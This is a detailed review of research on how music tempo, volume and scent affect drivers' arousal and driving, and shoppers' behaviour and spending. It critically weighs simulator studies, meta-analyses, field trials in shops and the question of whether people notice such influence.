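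Drivers reported more arousal with any version of the track than in silence. Speeding the track up seemed to raise arousal slightly further, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. Slowing it down did not measurably lower heart rate or self-reported arousal compared with the original. A car maker who wanted only to keep drivers calm would therefore have done better to turn the music off, although drivers found the original track more pleasant than silence.

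A larger change had a clearer effect. In the first of three experiments in *Does the Tempo of Music Impact Human Behavior Behind the Wheel?*, Navarro, Osiurak and Reynaud (2018) slowed down or sped up 24 drivers' favourite tracks by 30%, from an average of 105 beats a minute to 74 or 137. Drivers reported less arousal with the slowed track than with the original, but they also found it less pleasant. Someone who loves a song would almost certainly notice it playing 30% too slowly, so this result does not show that a car could calm drivers without their noticing.

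Other results from the same experiment fit poorly with a simple theory of tempo. Heart rate was highest with the original track, by 2.7 beats a minute on average, not with the faster version. Perhaps people respond most strongly to a favourite song when it sounds the way they remember it. Navarro and colleagues also played a metronome at the same three tempos, and it changed neither heart rate nor self-reported arousal. If the body simply synchronised with any regular beat, the metronome should have had some effect.

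In *Interactive effects of task load and music tempo*, Karageorghis, Kuan and colleagues (2022) compared tempos much further apart. Their 46 drivers, half of them women, drove through a busy city and along a quieter highway. In each setting they drove for eight minutes with fast songs (130 to 140 beats a minute), with slow songs (60 to 70) and without music. In the city, drivers rated their arousal on average at 5.7 on a nine-point scale with fast songs, 3.9 with slow songs and 5.2 without music. On the highway the averages were 4.9, 3.1 and 3.1. Slow songs therefore seem to have calmed drivers in heavy traffic and made no difference on the highway, where drivers were already calm.

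This is the best evidence for the first link, because every driver went through every condition and the ratings differed by almost two points. Yet the drivers' average heart rate differed by only about 0.3 beats a minute between fast and slow songs. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the intervals between heartbeats, fell with fast music on one of the two measures Karageorghis and colleagues used. A car that relied only on average pulse would have missed a change that the drivers clearly reported.

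Wen, Sze and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Music Listening on Physiological Condition, Mental Workload, and Driving Performance*, did find differences in heart rate. Compared with silence, their 20 students had faster pulses with rock and slower pulses with light music. The type of music accounted for about 85% of the variation in heart rate that remained after the analysis had set other influences aside. No other experiment here found an effect nearly as large, and the result needs repeating with more people. The students could also choose their own tracks and volume, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tempo from those of loudness and taste.

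In *The influence of music on mood and performance while driving* (2012), van der Zwaag and colleagues chose music individually for each driver and found that it had no effect on heart rate. But drivers breathed more slowly with music than without, and music helped them stay in the mood they had started in. Breathing may therefore be a better guide to a driver's response than heart rate, at least for some kinds of music. Karageorghis and colleagues also describe a finding by van der Zwaag's group that an abrupt switch from stimulating to sedative music left drivers calmer and improved their driving, though a driver would be very likely to notice such a switch.

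*Psychological Empowerment on the Streets* (2026) extended these experiments to simulated self-driving cars, pairing each kind of music with a different driving scene. Calm music at 70 to 80 beats a minute, paired with a complicated city scene, produced the largest rises in pleasure and dominance (the feeling of being in control) and the smallest rise in arousal. Because the music and the scene changed together, the results cannot separate their effects.

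### Whether the change in arousal alters driving

In Navarro and Reynaud's experiment, drivers first followed another car for two and a half minutes and then drove freely for about 30 seconds. The four conditions did not differ significantly in the gap drivers kept, their speed or how often they corrected the steering. Navarro and Reynaud do not rule out an effect of tempo, because a 10% change may have been too small. However, a system that has to stay unnoticed can only make small changes.

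Navarro and colleagues found that changing the tempo of drivers' favourite track by 30% had no significant effect on driving. But playing the track at its normal speed shortened the gap that drivers kept to the car in front by 0.63 seconds, or about 16%, compared with silence. In the second of their three experiments, they played the tracks Brodsky had used and again found no direct effect of tempo.

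Their third experiment sorted tracks by how arousing people found them, regardless of tempo. With arousing tracks, drivers matched their speed more closely to the changing speed of the car in front. But music also led drivers to leave less distance to that car, and Navarro and colleagues think the smaller safety margin cancelled out the gain in responsiveness. They had expected driving to be best at moderate arousal, but instead one aspect of driving improved while another got worse. A designer who wants to set a target level of arousal would first have to decide how much following distance to give up for a quicker response.

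These experiments also suggest that tempo is a poor predictor of how music affects drivers. A system would have a better basis for choosing tracks if it used each listener's responses instead.

Karageorghis and colleagues assessed risk more directly, by rating videos of how people behaved at four moments in the city drive. At the traffic light, the average risk rating was 1.46 with fast songs and 1.20 both with slow songs and in silence. At the pedestrian crossing, ratings were higher with fast songs (1.41) and slow songs (1.17) than in silence (0.87). Drivers were going faster in silence at that point, which makes the higher ratings with music harder to interpret. When a vehicle cut in or a rubbish lorry blocked the road, music made no significant difference.

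Slow songs made city drivers calmer than silence did, but no safer on these ratings. Karageorghis and colleagues had predicted that fast music would lead to more risk-taking in the city. They did not accept that prediction overall, but they still advise drivers to be careful with fast music in town. How hard people found the driving depended much more on the setting than on the music.

Other simulator studies point in a similar direction but have weaker comparisons. *Psychological, psychophysiological and behavioural effects of participant-selected vs. researcher-selected music* (Karageorghis, Mouchlianitis and colleagues, 2021) found that 27 young men used the brake less when they listened to slow songs they had picked. The control condition was traffic noise instead of silence, so part of the benefit may have come from escaping the noise. Wen and colleagues found that students crossed lanes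 more often and varied their speed more with rock than with light music or silence. Van der Zwaag and colleagues found that music did no harm even when they narrowed the lanes to make driving harder.

*BCMI-Driven Motion Control Detection* (2026) reports that music reduced steering deviations on a straight simulated road. People drove for six minutes without music and then for three minutes with it. The music always came second, so they may have steered better simply because they had settled into the task.

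Brodsky later compared music that drivers liked with music designed to help them drive safely. Karageorghis and colleagues (2021) report that, in Brodsky's experiment with Slor, drivers made more miscalculations and committed more violations with their preferred music. In Brodsky's study with Kizner, a sedative programme improved safety-related behaviour in real cars compared with stimulating music the drivers had chosen. These comparisons support the idea that a car might sometimes choose music better than its driver. They do not show that the designed music was safer than silence, or whether a driver would accept having her music replaced.

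### Long drives and tired drivers

Li and colleagues studied fatigue in 16 drivers aged 20 to 35 on a real motorway in Jiangsu, China. Each driver made four 140-minute trips. After 80 minutes without music, they spent the last hour either still in silence or listening to one of three recordings of the classical piece "Moonlight Over the Spring River", at 42, 92 or 122 beats a minute. Each recording lasted about five minutes and played on repeat, so a driver heard it about a dozen times.

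Li and colleagues estimated fatigue from the strength of different brain waves, using the ratio

*R* = (α + θ) / β

Alpha (α) and theta (θ) waves strengthen as a person tires, while the faster beta (β) waves weaken, so a higher *R* means more fatigue. During the first half-hour of music, all three recordings reduced fatigue compared with silence. In the final half-hour, however, drivers were more tired with slow music than in silence. *R* averaged 1.33 with slow music, 1.28 in silence and 1.19 with fast music.

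Fast music also worsened drivers' attention as the trip went on. Li and colleagues recommend a medium tempo for long drives. In the final half-hour, medium-tempo music did not differ significantly from silence on the brain-wave measure, but drivers' eyes moved faster with it, which suggests less fatigue. The three recordings came from different performers, so, as in Brodsky's study, something other than tempo may explain the results.

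Given the reversal after 30 minutes, a rule such as "play slow music when the pulse is high" might help a driver through a traffic jam but make the same driver drowsy an hour later. Designers therefore have a reason to make the car keep measuring the driver's state, or at least to limit how long it plays calming music.

*Dual-phase effects of emotional music on driving fatigue* (2025) distinguishes two uses of music during a 60-minute simulated drive. Background music may delay fatigue, while new music after about 40 minutes may rouse a driver who is already tired. The second use seems less suited to influencing drivers unnoticed, since music that rouses people probably has to attract their attention.

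### Combining the experiments

With samples this small, pooling the results ought to help. Ghojazadeh, Farhoudi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of music on driving performance and physiological and psychological indicators*, combined 19 studies with 987 participants. These studies contained 91 measures of driving, of which 49 favoured music and 42 went against it. For some outcomes, Ghojazadeh and colleagues could calculate an average standardised mean difference between driving with music and driving without it:

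| Outcome | Studies (people) | Average effect of music | 95% confidence interval | Heterogeneity (*I*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 5 (206) | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 25% |
| Self-reported arousal | 5 (169) | 0.07 | −1.57 to 1.71 | 99.1% |
| Mental load | 3 (101) | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.18 | 15.5% |
| Driving speed | 4 (222) | −0.24 | −0.63 to 0.15 | 73.3% |
| Reaction or response time | 3 (92) | −3.27 | −5.06 to −1.48 | 98.9% |

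The effect on heart rate is believable but small. If drivers' heart rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, an effect of 0.15 means that music raised them by 1.5 beats a minute. Even this may be too high, because a statistical test suggested publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. The increase is also a problem for the calming car, since Ghojazadeh and colleagues report that music raised heart rate at slow tempos as well as fast ones.

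For self-reported arousal, the interval is so wide that music might have a very large effect in either direction or none at all. For speed, the interval includes zero. The differences in speed for loud and medium-volume music were 0.01 and 0.02, which are effectively nothing, although Ghojazadeh and colleagues write that such music increases speed. Quiet music reduced speed by an average of 1.17, which is a large effect.

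The effect on reaction time is probably the least trustworthy result in the table, although it looks like the strongest. A difference of 3.27 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen driver with music reacted faster than one without it about 99 times in 100. For quiet music the estimate was 6.10, which would leave almost no overlap between the two groups. Background music is very unlikely to change reaction times that much.

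Very large values can arise when researchers mistake a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, for a standard deviation. With 25 people, this mistake makes an effect look five times as large as it is. Nothing in the paper shows that it happened here, but the original studies reported their results in both forms. Ghojazadeh and colleagues also repeated some results under several headings when a study had not reported each volume or tempo separately, which gives those results extra weight. The test for publication bias was also positive for reaction time.

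An *I*² of 99% means that an estimated 99% of the variation between the studies' results reflects something other than chance. The studies may have measured different things, or some may contain errors. In either case, their average does not describe what would happen in any particular car.

Faster reactions can also be less accurate. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarises an experiment in which people decided nearly 30 milliseconds sooner with slow or fast music than in silence, but music reduced the odds of a correct response by 11 to 13%. Tempo made no significant difference. If decision times had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a gain of 30 would be an effect size of 0.3, less than a tenth of the pooled figure.

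An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, by Millet, Ahn and Chattah, was less favourable to music. It found that music worsened drivers' control of speed and distance and led to more collisions, according to Karageorghis and colleagues (2021). Neither meta-analysis establishes whether changing the music a driver is already playing would improve her driving.

### Album releases and road deaths

Crashes are too rare for small experiments on real roads to measure, so some researchers look for patterns in national statistics. In *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026) studied days when millions of people suddenly wanted to hear the same new music. They released a working paper in February 2026, and *JAMA Network Open* published the study in August.

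One study looked at the ten albums with the most first-day streams between 2017 and 2022, by musicians such as Taylor Swift, Drake and Bad Bunny. On release days, an average of 139.1 people died on US roads, compared with 120.9 on the ten days before and after. This is a rise of about 15%, or roughly 182 extra deaths over the ten release days. Music streams rose by about 43%, from 86.1 million to 123.3 million a day.

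Record companies do not choose release dates according to road conditions, so the timing works somewhat like an experiment. But most albums come out on Fridays, when traffic differs from other days. Leistner (2026), in *Major album releases linked to 15% rise in traffic deaths, study finds*, reports that the rise in traffic deaths remained when Patel and colleagues looked only at Fridays. They also repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates, most of which showed a smaller increase than the real release days.

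Patel and colleagues suspect that phone use contributed to the deaths, but stress that their study does not show streaming caused them. Someone who wants to hear a new album while driving may unlock a phone, open an app, search for the artist and pick a track. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can’t wait to listen?*, Patel had the idea for the study after drifting out of his lane while scrolling for a song his wife had recommended.

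Some details fit this explanation. The rise was larger among younger drivers and among people alone in the car, who had no passenger to find the music for them. Drivers also tended to be sober, which counts against release parties as the cause. But Anupam Jena, the study's senior author, told the Harvard Gazette that excitement or louder music could also be responsible. Excitement is a form of arousal, so arousal remains a possible cause. The study cannot establish any of these causes because the researchers did not know whether the drivers who crashed were using a phone or even listening to music.

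*Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, quotes a reanalysis by Gaurav Sood. He confirmed that deaths were unusually high on the original release days, by 16 to 23 depending on the method. If streaming caused the extra deaths, bigger releases should have brought more of them, but Sood found a correlation of −0.18 between streams and extra deaths. Swift's *Tortured Poets* drew 313 million streams on the biggest day in Spotify's history, when there were about two fewer deaths than expected. *Her Loss* drew 97 million, with 63 more deaths than expected, and accounts for about a third of the effect. Seven major albums from 2023 and 2024, which the original study did not cover, averaged 1.4 extra deaths.

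The figures for single albums are weak evidence. When about 120 people die on a typical day, chance alone often moves the count by about 11 in either direction, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. The average for the seven later albums is stronger evidence, because it is far below the 18 extra deaths that Patel and colleagues found. A reader of the blog also noticed that five of the original ten albums came out within ten days of another album on the list, so some of the days treated as ordinary were themselves release days. Roeseler has proposed a replication that includes the years after 2022, in an entry with the same title as the paper on a website that collects studies worth repeating.

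For now, the rise on the original dates is better established than any explanation of it. If Patel and colleagues are right about phones, cars that choose the music could help drivers regardless of its effect on mood, because a driver who never has to search for a song can keep her eyes on the road.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers run experiments that would be dangerous in traffic. *Research on auditory and olfactory regulation methods for abnormal driver emotions* (2025), a study of sound and scent, required people to drive while upset, so it used the video game *Forza Horizon 5*. It cites evidence that people's bodies respond to simulated driving much as they do to real driving, which supports using simulators to test whether music changes arousal. The evidence gives less support for using them to test whether arousal changes driving, because a crash in a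 game has no real consequences for the driver. Brodsky's drivers went far above the speed limit, while Navarro and Reynaud's averaged less than 60 km/h where the limit was 90, so neither group seems to have driven as people ordinarily do.

Most of the simulated drives were also short. Eight minutes is too short for people to tire of calming music, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that they might with more time. A single session also can't show how people are affected when their car soothes them every day for a year.

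The drivers in the studies that Ghojazadeh and colleagues pooled were mostly young, averaging 23.9 years of age and less than five years of driving experience. Age may influence how music affects drivers. Karageorghis and colleagues (2022) found that fast music raised arousal above the level in silence among middle-aged drivers but not among young ones. Car settings based on data from young drivers might therefore suit middle-aged ones badly.

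Researchers chose the music in about 62% of the pooled experiments, whereas most drivers choose their own. Ghojazadeh and colleagues describe a study by Cassidy and MacDonald in which people playing a driving game enjoyed themselves more and felt less distracted with music they had picked. Highly arousing music picked by the researchers had the opposite effect. An experiment with unfamiliar tracks may therefore measure people's irritation at the choice as well as their response to the tempo.

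Finally, these volunteers knew they were taking part in research, and many wore heart monitors or electrodes. Most experiments set the music before the drive and compared whole drives. To test the calming car, researchers would have to alter a song gradually during the drive, ask drivers afterwards whether they had noticed, and compare them with drivers who heard the same song unaltered.

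## Field experiments on music and scent in shops

Experiments in shops avoid some of the problems of driving-simulator studies. Customers spend their own money, most do not know they are in an experiment, and the tills record what they buy. A chain can vary the music in many shops at once, giving researchers far larger samples than the 20 to 50 drivers in most simulator studies.

### From a 38% rise to a 12% rise

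The best-known result comes from a supermarket where R. E. Milliman varied the music for nine weeks. Each day the shop played fast music, slow music or none, according to the podcast Skeptoid. Slow meant 72 beats a minute and fast meant more than 90, according to Retail Design Lab's *Speed of movement of the consumer*. Milliman reported in 1982 that customers moved more slowly with slow music and that sales were 38.2% higher than with fast music.

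The 38% is the difference between slow and fast music, not the gain from playing music at all. Pham's *The Effects of Background Music on Consumer Behavior*, a student review, notes that customers' pace did not differ significantly between slow music and silence. Fast music may therefore have lowered sales at least as much as slow music raised them. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2012) adds that Milliman did not report adjusting his results for outside influences such as the weather.

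The usual explanation is that slower customers spend longer among the goods and so buy more, whatever their mood. Milliman's 1986 restaurant study partly fits this explanation. Pham reports that diners took longer over their meals with slow music and spent more on drinks, but no more on food. Caldwell and Hibbert later found higher spending on both. However, a fast-food restaurant that needs its tables for new customers loses money when diners eat slowly.

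An older experiment gives reason to doubt the link between time and spending. Smith and Curnow (1966), in *"Arousal hypothesis" and the effects of music on purchasing behavior*, alternated loud and soft music in two large supermarkets and observed 1,100 customers. Customers left sooner when the music was loud, but spent about as much and were about as satisfied. They may have done the same shopping faster.

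In *Effects of music in service environments*, Herrington and Capella (1996) also found that tempo had no observable effect in a supermarket, and volume had none either. How much shoppers liked the music did affect how long they stayed and how much they spent. This is harder to interpret than a result about tempo, because researchers can choose the tempo but not shoppers' tastes, and people who like the music in a shop may also like the shop. In *Effects of Store Music on Shopping Behavior*, Yalch and Spangenberg (1990) had already warned clothing stores against choosing music solely to please customers, and recommended different music in areas that appeal to different age groups.

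Knoferle and colleagues suspected that Milliman's effect depends on a song's mode, meaning whether it is in a major or minor key. Western listeners tend to hear major keys as happy and minor keys as sad. To test this, they made four playlists of 24 songs each from a pool of 330 pop and rock songs. Software estimated each song's tempo and mode, and a musicologist corrected the errors. The slow playlists averaged about 84 beats a minute and the fast ones about 160. Three Swiss department stores played them on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays for four weeks in 2010.

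Slow songs in a minor key led to about 12% higher sales than fast songs in a minor key. In a major key, tempo made practically no difference. Knoferle and colleagues consider their 12% more realistic than Milliman's 38% because they adjusted for the weather, the day and the week.

Even the 12% figure comes from only three days of each playlist, because all three stores played the same playlist at the same time. The analysis used hourly takings from 60 tills and allowed for lasting differences between tills, departments and stores, but not for other things that make one day busier than another, such as a local event. One unusually good Saturday could therefore explain much of the difference, so the result is less certain than its very small p-values suggest.

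### Crowded shops and tired shoppers

Customers who feel hemmed in by a crowded shop may leave before buying all they otherwise would. In *An upbeat crowd*, Knoeferle, Paus and Vossen (2017) tested whether music could counter this. For six weeks they varied the music in small grocery shops in northern Europe and measured how crowded the shops were. Spending per customer first rose with crowding and then fell. Fast music strongly increased spending when the shops were crowded, because customers bought more items, not more expensive ones.

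The press release reprinted as *Lively tunes boost sales in crowded stores* (2017) puts the increase at roughly 8% compared with no music. It reports 43,676 observations from 460 shops, while the paper's abstract gives six shops. Six is much more plausible, because 460 shops would have supplied only about two baskets a day each.

When shops were less busy, music made no difference, whatever its tempo. Farbrot (2017), writing for the business school where Knoeferle works, suggests that the manager of a small grocery shop may as well switch it off then.

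The experiment found no benefit from playing slow music in crowded shops, although common sense suggests it would calm people. The researchers' explanation, in a conference abstract reproduced by AudioSparx's *Lively Tunes Boost Sales in Crowded Stores* (2017), is that people who are tense because strangers stand too close look for a cause. If lively music is playing, they attribute some of the tension to it, and the crowd bothers them less. Music would then work by changing how customers explain their arousal, and would not have to change the arousal itself. Customers would have to be at least dimly aware of the music to blame it.

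The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they could not assign crowds to shops at random, as they could with music. Busy hours may bring in different people, such as workers buying lunch, and fast music may suit them for reasons unrelated to crowding.

Ahlbom and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends*, found that music raised supermarket spending from Monday to Thursday but had no significant effect at weekends. Three Stockholm supermarkets switched between popular songs, instrumental background music and silence over three weeks, during which customers made about 150,000 shopping trips. The Monday-to-Thursday increase was more than 10%, according to the University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023). The two kinds of music worked equally well.

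Jens Nordfält, one of the researchers, told Supermarket News that store managers had expected the opposite. Ahlbom and colleagues think music helps on weekdays because shoppers are tired. In their view, tired people examine their purchases less closely, and pleasant music lifts their mood, so they stay longer and buy more. Weekend shoppers are more relaxed, so music affects them less.

To test this, the researchers asked 600 people in the United States to imagine shopping on a weekday or at the weekend and choose items from a list. Half of the participants heard music. Kanebridge News' *Shopping During the Week?* reports that music raised weekday mood scores from 3.96 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change weekend scores. The scale combined tiredness, stress, happiness and excitement, so the result cannot show whether music made people calmer, livelier or more content.

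A follow-up in one of the supermarkets found a much larger effect. Weekday customers spent an average of $23.31 with music and $14.96 without it, a difference of 56%. The first experiment gave no reason to expect such a large gap, and chance or other differences between the days probably explain part of it. Even 150,000 trips provide less evidence than the number suggests, because everyone in a shop hears the same music at the same time, so the researchers were comparing a limited number of days in three shops.

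### A trial in 140 shops

Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025), in *Background Music in Retail*, dealt with this problem by using many more shops. Most of the earlier field studies of tempo that they list were small. Herrington and Capella studied 140 shoppers in one supermarket, Caldwell and Hibbert studied 62 customers in one restaurant, and another restaurant study covered ten groups of diners. Krywuczky and colleagues worked with all 140 Dutch branches of a beauty retailer for six weeks in March and April 2024. Half the branches played slow music and half played fast.

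A professional music company prepared playlists that differed only in tempo. The researchers sorted the shops into four types, such as busy branches and premium ones, and randomly split each type evenly between slow and fast music. They repeated the draw until the two groups had nearly equal turnover for the same weeks of 2023, so that chance would not put most of the successful shops in one group.

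They expected slow music to sell more. Average weekly turnover was in fact slightly lower with slow music, by 7.3 points, with a standard error of 17.1. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

−7.3 ± 1.96 × 17.1, or about −41 to +26 points.

The retailer disguised its figures by dividing them by an undisclosed number, so a point has no obvious meaning. The results imply, however, that a typical branch took roughly 200 points a week and a busy one roughly 500. For the average branch, a 38% rise would then be at least 76 points, far outside the interval, so slow music did not have the effect in these shops that Milliman reported. A 12% rise would be at least 24 points, and more than 26 unless very few branches were busy, so the trial probably rules that out too. It cannot rule out a rise or fall of 5%, which would be between 10 and 25 points.

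A second analysis compared how turnover changed over time in the two groups. The result was again better for fast music, by 25 points, and again not significant. The interval for slow music relative to fast runs from about −67 to +16 points, so the largest benefit from slow music within it is smaller than in the first analysis.

Sales in 2023 were a surprisingly poor predictor of sales in 2024. Among shops of the same type, a branch that took 100 points more than another in 2023 took only about 6 points more in 2024. Successful shops normally stay successful, so either this retailer's sales fluctuate a great deal or something is wrong with the figures. If the 2023 sales had been a better predictor, the trial could have measured the effect of tempo more precisely.

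Krywuczky and colleagues did find a difference among members of the retailer's loyalty scheme, whose sales measure was 3.6 points higher with slow music (p = .013, interval 0.8 to 6.4). They suggest that regular customers associate the shop more strongly with its music, or arrive in a mood to browse, while other customers fetch what they need and leave.

This finding is tentative because the measure seems to be a share of sales rather than a total. Krywuczky and colleagues call it "Member Sales Participation" and describe it as the sales attributed to members, but it was highest in the types of shop with the lowest turnover, which would be odd for a total. A share can rise because members buy more or because other customers buy less, and either is possible here since total turnover did not rise.

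Krywuczky and colleagues also analysed turnover per customer and the number of new members, but did not report the results. Testing four outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction would require a p-value below .0125; the one here is slightly above that. The result is more credible because they had predicted that loyal customers would respond more strongly, and because the second analysis found nearly the same difference.

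The trial also suggests that a single shop would struggle to find its best tempo. Six weeks of data from 140 shops were not enough to establish whether slow music changes turnover by 5%, so software that compares takings on slow and fast days in one shop will often pick a tempo because of a chance run of good days. A large chain that pools its data for a year or more is more likely to find small effects.

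### Average effects of music and scent

The meta-analysis by Roschk and colleagues puts these trials in a wider context, though it does not test tempo. The table gives its average correlations for the presence of music and of scent.

| Outcome | Music | Scent |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.042 (not significant) | 0.079 |
| Pleasure | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Satisfaction | 0.226 | 0.183 |
| Behavioural intentions, including spending | 0.130 | 0.054 |

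Music had its largest effect on satisfaction, which is a judgement about the shop, and a smaller effect on the pleasure customers felt. So people may think better of a shop that plays music without feeling much different. Only five studies measured music's effect on satisfaction, but their results agreed fairly well.

Scent made even less difference to people's intentions. A randomly chosen customer from a scented shop would score higher than one from an unscented shop about 53 times in 100. Individual results ranged from −0.15 to 0.46, so scent sometimes seems to put people off. Roschk and colleagues stress that a stimulus should suit its surroundings, as the smell of roasted coffee suits a café, and warn that a mismatch can backfire.

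Effects tended to be larger where customers buy a service. Music's correlation with intentions averaged 0.20 in service settings and 0.11 in shops. For scent, the averages were 0.34 and 0.04, but the 0.34 comes from only two studies. Roschk and colleagues explain that customers can inspect a coat before buying it, but they have less information when choosing a restaurant or hotel and may rely more on the atmosphere.

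Scent also gave more pleasure in studies with a higher share of women (0.18) than in studies with a lower share (0.07). Music affected intentions more in studies with fewer women (0.17 against almost nothing), although the near-zero figure comes from only three studies. These differences would interest anyone who wants to tailor surroundings to individuals, but they are differences between studies that also varied in other ways, and they do not show how any particular woman or man would react.

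*Setting the tone with the tune* (Garlin and Owen, 2006), an earlier meta-analysis of 32 studies, likewise found that background music had small to moderate effects on feelings, time spent and what the business gained. A further meta-analysis in Ahlbom and colleagues' paper supports their finding that music helps on weekdays but not at weekends.

### Why arousal is not the proven route

The theory behind the calming car depends on changes in arousal, and many accounts of shop music borrow it. Evidence from shops gives little support to the idea that music works this way. In the five studies that Roschk and colleagues classed as retail, the average correlation between music and arousal was 0.02. They suggest that music is too subtle to stand out against the chatter of other customers.

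The average effect of music on arousal was close to zero, but individual studies ranged from −0.27 to 0.27. Calm music may have lowered arousal in some studies while lively music raised it in others, and averaging would largely cancel these effects out. A fairer test would compare slow with fast music and measure customers' arousal as well as their spending.

However, colour can change arousal without much benefit to a shop. Roschk and colleagues found that warm colours such as red and orange were more arousing than cool ones such as blue (0.157), but customers were less satisfied with warm colours (−0.254), and their intentions did not differ significantly.

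The best support for the arousal route comes from research on food choice. *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy* (2019) describes a pilot study, two field experiments and five laboratory studies of volume. Quiet music or noise relaxed people, who then bought more healthy food than they did with loud music or none. Loud music excited them and led to less healthy choices. A retailer that looked only at total sales could miss such an effect. Sullivan's *The impact of pitch, volume and tempo on the atmospheric effects of music* (2002) reports a restaurant experiment in which volume was the only feature of the music with a significant effect.

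Music can also influence shoppers through the associations it evokes. Pham describes a wine-shop experiment by Areni and Kim in which customers bought more expensive bottles when classical music was playing than when pop hits were, though they stayed no longer. The classical music may have suggested that expensive wine was the appropriate choice. Poljanšek calls a similar use of existing associations background hijacking, and it does not require a change in heart rate. Such results are not always reliable either. *In-store selection of wine* (2003), a larger repeat of the well-known study of French and German music and wine, found no significant effect among 435 visitors.

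The companies that supply background music seem to have reached a similar view. According to Skeptoid, they stopped trying to change listeners' energy levels decades ago and now try to create a particular mood or flavour. A retailer that installed cameras to estimate shoppers' arousal would be monitoring something that these experiments have not linked to sales. Sales records are a better guide and less intrusive.

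### Missing results and interested parties

Only two of the studies that Roschk and colleagues pooled came from unpublished papers, so publication bias could have made the averages in the table too high.

Roschk and colleagues checked for this by calculating how many unseen studies with no effect would make each average non-significant. For music and intentions the number is 314, above their minimum of 105. For music and pleasure it is 77, against a minimum of 70. For scent and arousal it is 49, against a minimum of 80, so they advise caution about that result. The method assumes that the unseen studies average exactly zero, so fewer would be needed if some found that music drove customers away. It also doesn't estimate how large the effects would be with the missing studies included.

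Another reason for caution is that the later experiments each found an effect under a different condition: in a minor key, in a crowd, on weekdays, among members. Shoppers may really be that sensitive to circumstances, or some of these results may be due to chance. If music has no effect, researchers who test five independent subgroups still have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result at the usual threshold. They could distinguish between these explanations by publishing a prediction and then testing the same condition in other shops. If the effects are real, an adaptive system could exploit them by playing fast music when the shop fills up and switching the music off when it empties.

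Some of the most impressive figures come from trials with commercial partners. For *Effects of Brand-Fit Music on Consumer Behavior*, Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Sporre (2017) worked with Soundtrack Your Brand, which sells music to businesses. In 16 Stockholm restaurants of one chain, songs chosen to fit the brand brought in 9.1% more revenue than songs that did not fit it. This comparison does not include silence. Cansler (2017) reports that random popular music reduced sales by more than 4% compared with no music. If that random music is the same as the music that did not fit the brand, the songs chosen to fit the brand increased revenue by only about 5% compared with silence.

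The result suits a company that sells carefully chosen playlists, and whose co-founder Ola Sars told Quartz that "the subconscious is very critical". The company would have had little reason to publicise a disappointing result. Its commercial interest does not make the result wrong, however, and the trial covered nearly two million transactions over five months.

Organisations that collect royalties also benefit when shops play music. AKM (2026), a report from an Austrian music rights society, says that after more than 40 years of research there is "no longer any doubt" that music can positively influence customers. It adds that shoppers and staff find a shop without music unpleasant. Music probably influences some customers in some shops, but the null results from Herrington and Capella, from quiet grocery shops and from weekends in Sweden leave plenty of doubt about whether it has an effect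 in any given case.

### What higher sales mean for shoppers

A rise in sales shows that the shop gained, but whether customers did depends on what they bought and why. According to the University of Bath's account of the Swedish experiments, people scrutinise their purchases less when music plays on weekdays, so they treat themselves to extra items or choose better versions of what they had planned to buy. A tired parent may be glad of the nicer cheese or may regret spending the money. To find out which, researchers would have to ask customers a few days later or check how much they threw away.

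Reduced scrutiny also worries critics of manipulation. On Noggle's account, whether a shop manipulates its customers depends on the manager's intentions, which we cannot infer from sales figures. Nordfält calls the effect "subconscious marketing" and recommends in-store sound systems as an attractive investment at about £12,000 a shop.

The crowded grocery shops are the most favourable case. If fast music makes a crowd easier to bear, customers benefit as well as the shop. But the press release also advises managers to prepare for a surge in impulse purchases, because the additional items were mostly cheap.

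In the Swiss department stores, the interests of shop and customer may have diverged. One explanation Knoferle and colleagues offer is that slow songs in a minor key made people sad, and that sad people spend more, either to cheer themselves up or without realising why. They cite laboratory studies in which sadness increased spending and the amount people ate. Another is that listeners simply enjoy slow songs more in a minor key, which would be harmless. The researchers did not measure mood, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Software that learned only from sales data would favour slow songs in a minor key whichever explanation was right.

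What the music leads people to buy also matters. Slow music led Milliman's diners to spend more on alcohol, while quiet music led customers in the 2019 experiments to choose healthier food. A health-conscious canteen could play quiet music in its customers' interest, although most of them would never know that the music had influenced them.

In *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales*, Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues (2019) let employees in some of a fashion chain's Stockholm shops influence the music through an app, and compared those shops with others. The experiment lasted 56 weeks and involved eight shops. Sales fell by an average of 6% where employees could influence the music. Interviews showed that they changed songs often and preferred high-intensity ones that did not fit the brand. The researchers conclude that owners might want to limit employees'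 influence over the music. This would protect sales but give less control to staff, who hear the music for much longer than any customer and cannot leave when they dislike a song.

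## Whether people notice, and what telling them changes

Sales figures and steering data record what people did but not what they were aware of. Researchers have to ask customers whether they noticed the music or knew that it affected them, and the answers depend a good deal on how and when researchers ask.

### Asking people what they noticed

The simplest method is an exit questionnaire, in which a researcher asks customers as they leave whether the music influenced them. Some researchers ask only whether customers remember any music, which shows whether they noticed the music but not whether they noticed its effect. In a more careful method, called funnel debriefing, the researcher starts with a broad question such as "Why did you choose that one?" and gradually narrows to the music. The music comes last because asking about it reveals what the researcher suspects.

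A customer who denies any influence may still have been aware of it at the time. She may have forgotten it before she was asked, or she may not want to admit to a stranger that accordion music affected her choice of wine. A question about the music may also miss the reason she was aware of. Suppose the music reminded her of a holiday in Provence, and the memory made her want a French bottle. She could know that this was why she chose it and still sincerely answer that the music had nothing to do with it.

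The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that faults like these have led researchers to exaggerate unconscious influence. They want awareness tests to be reliable, cover whatever drove the choice, take place as soon as possible after it, and give people good conditions for remembering.

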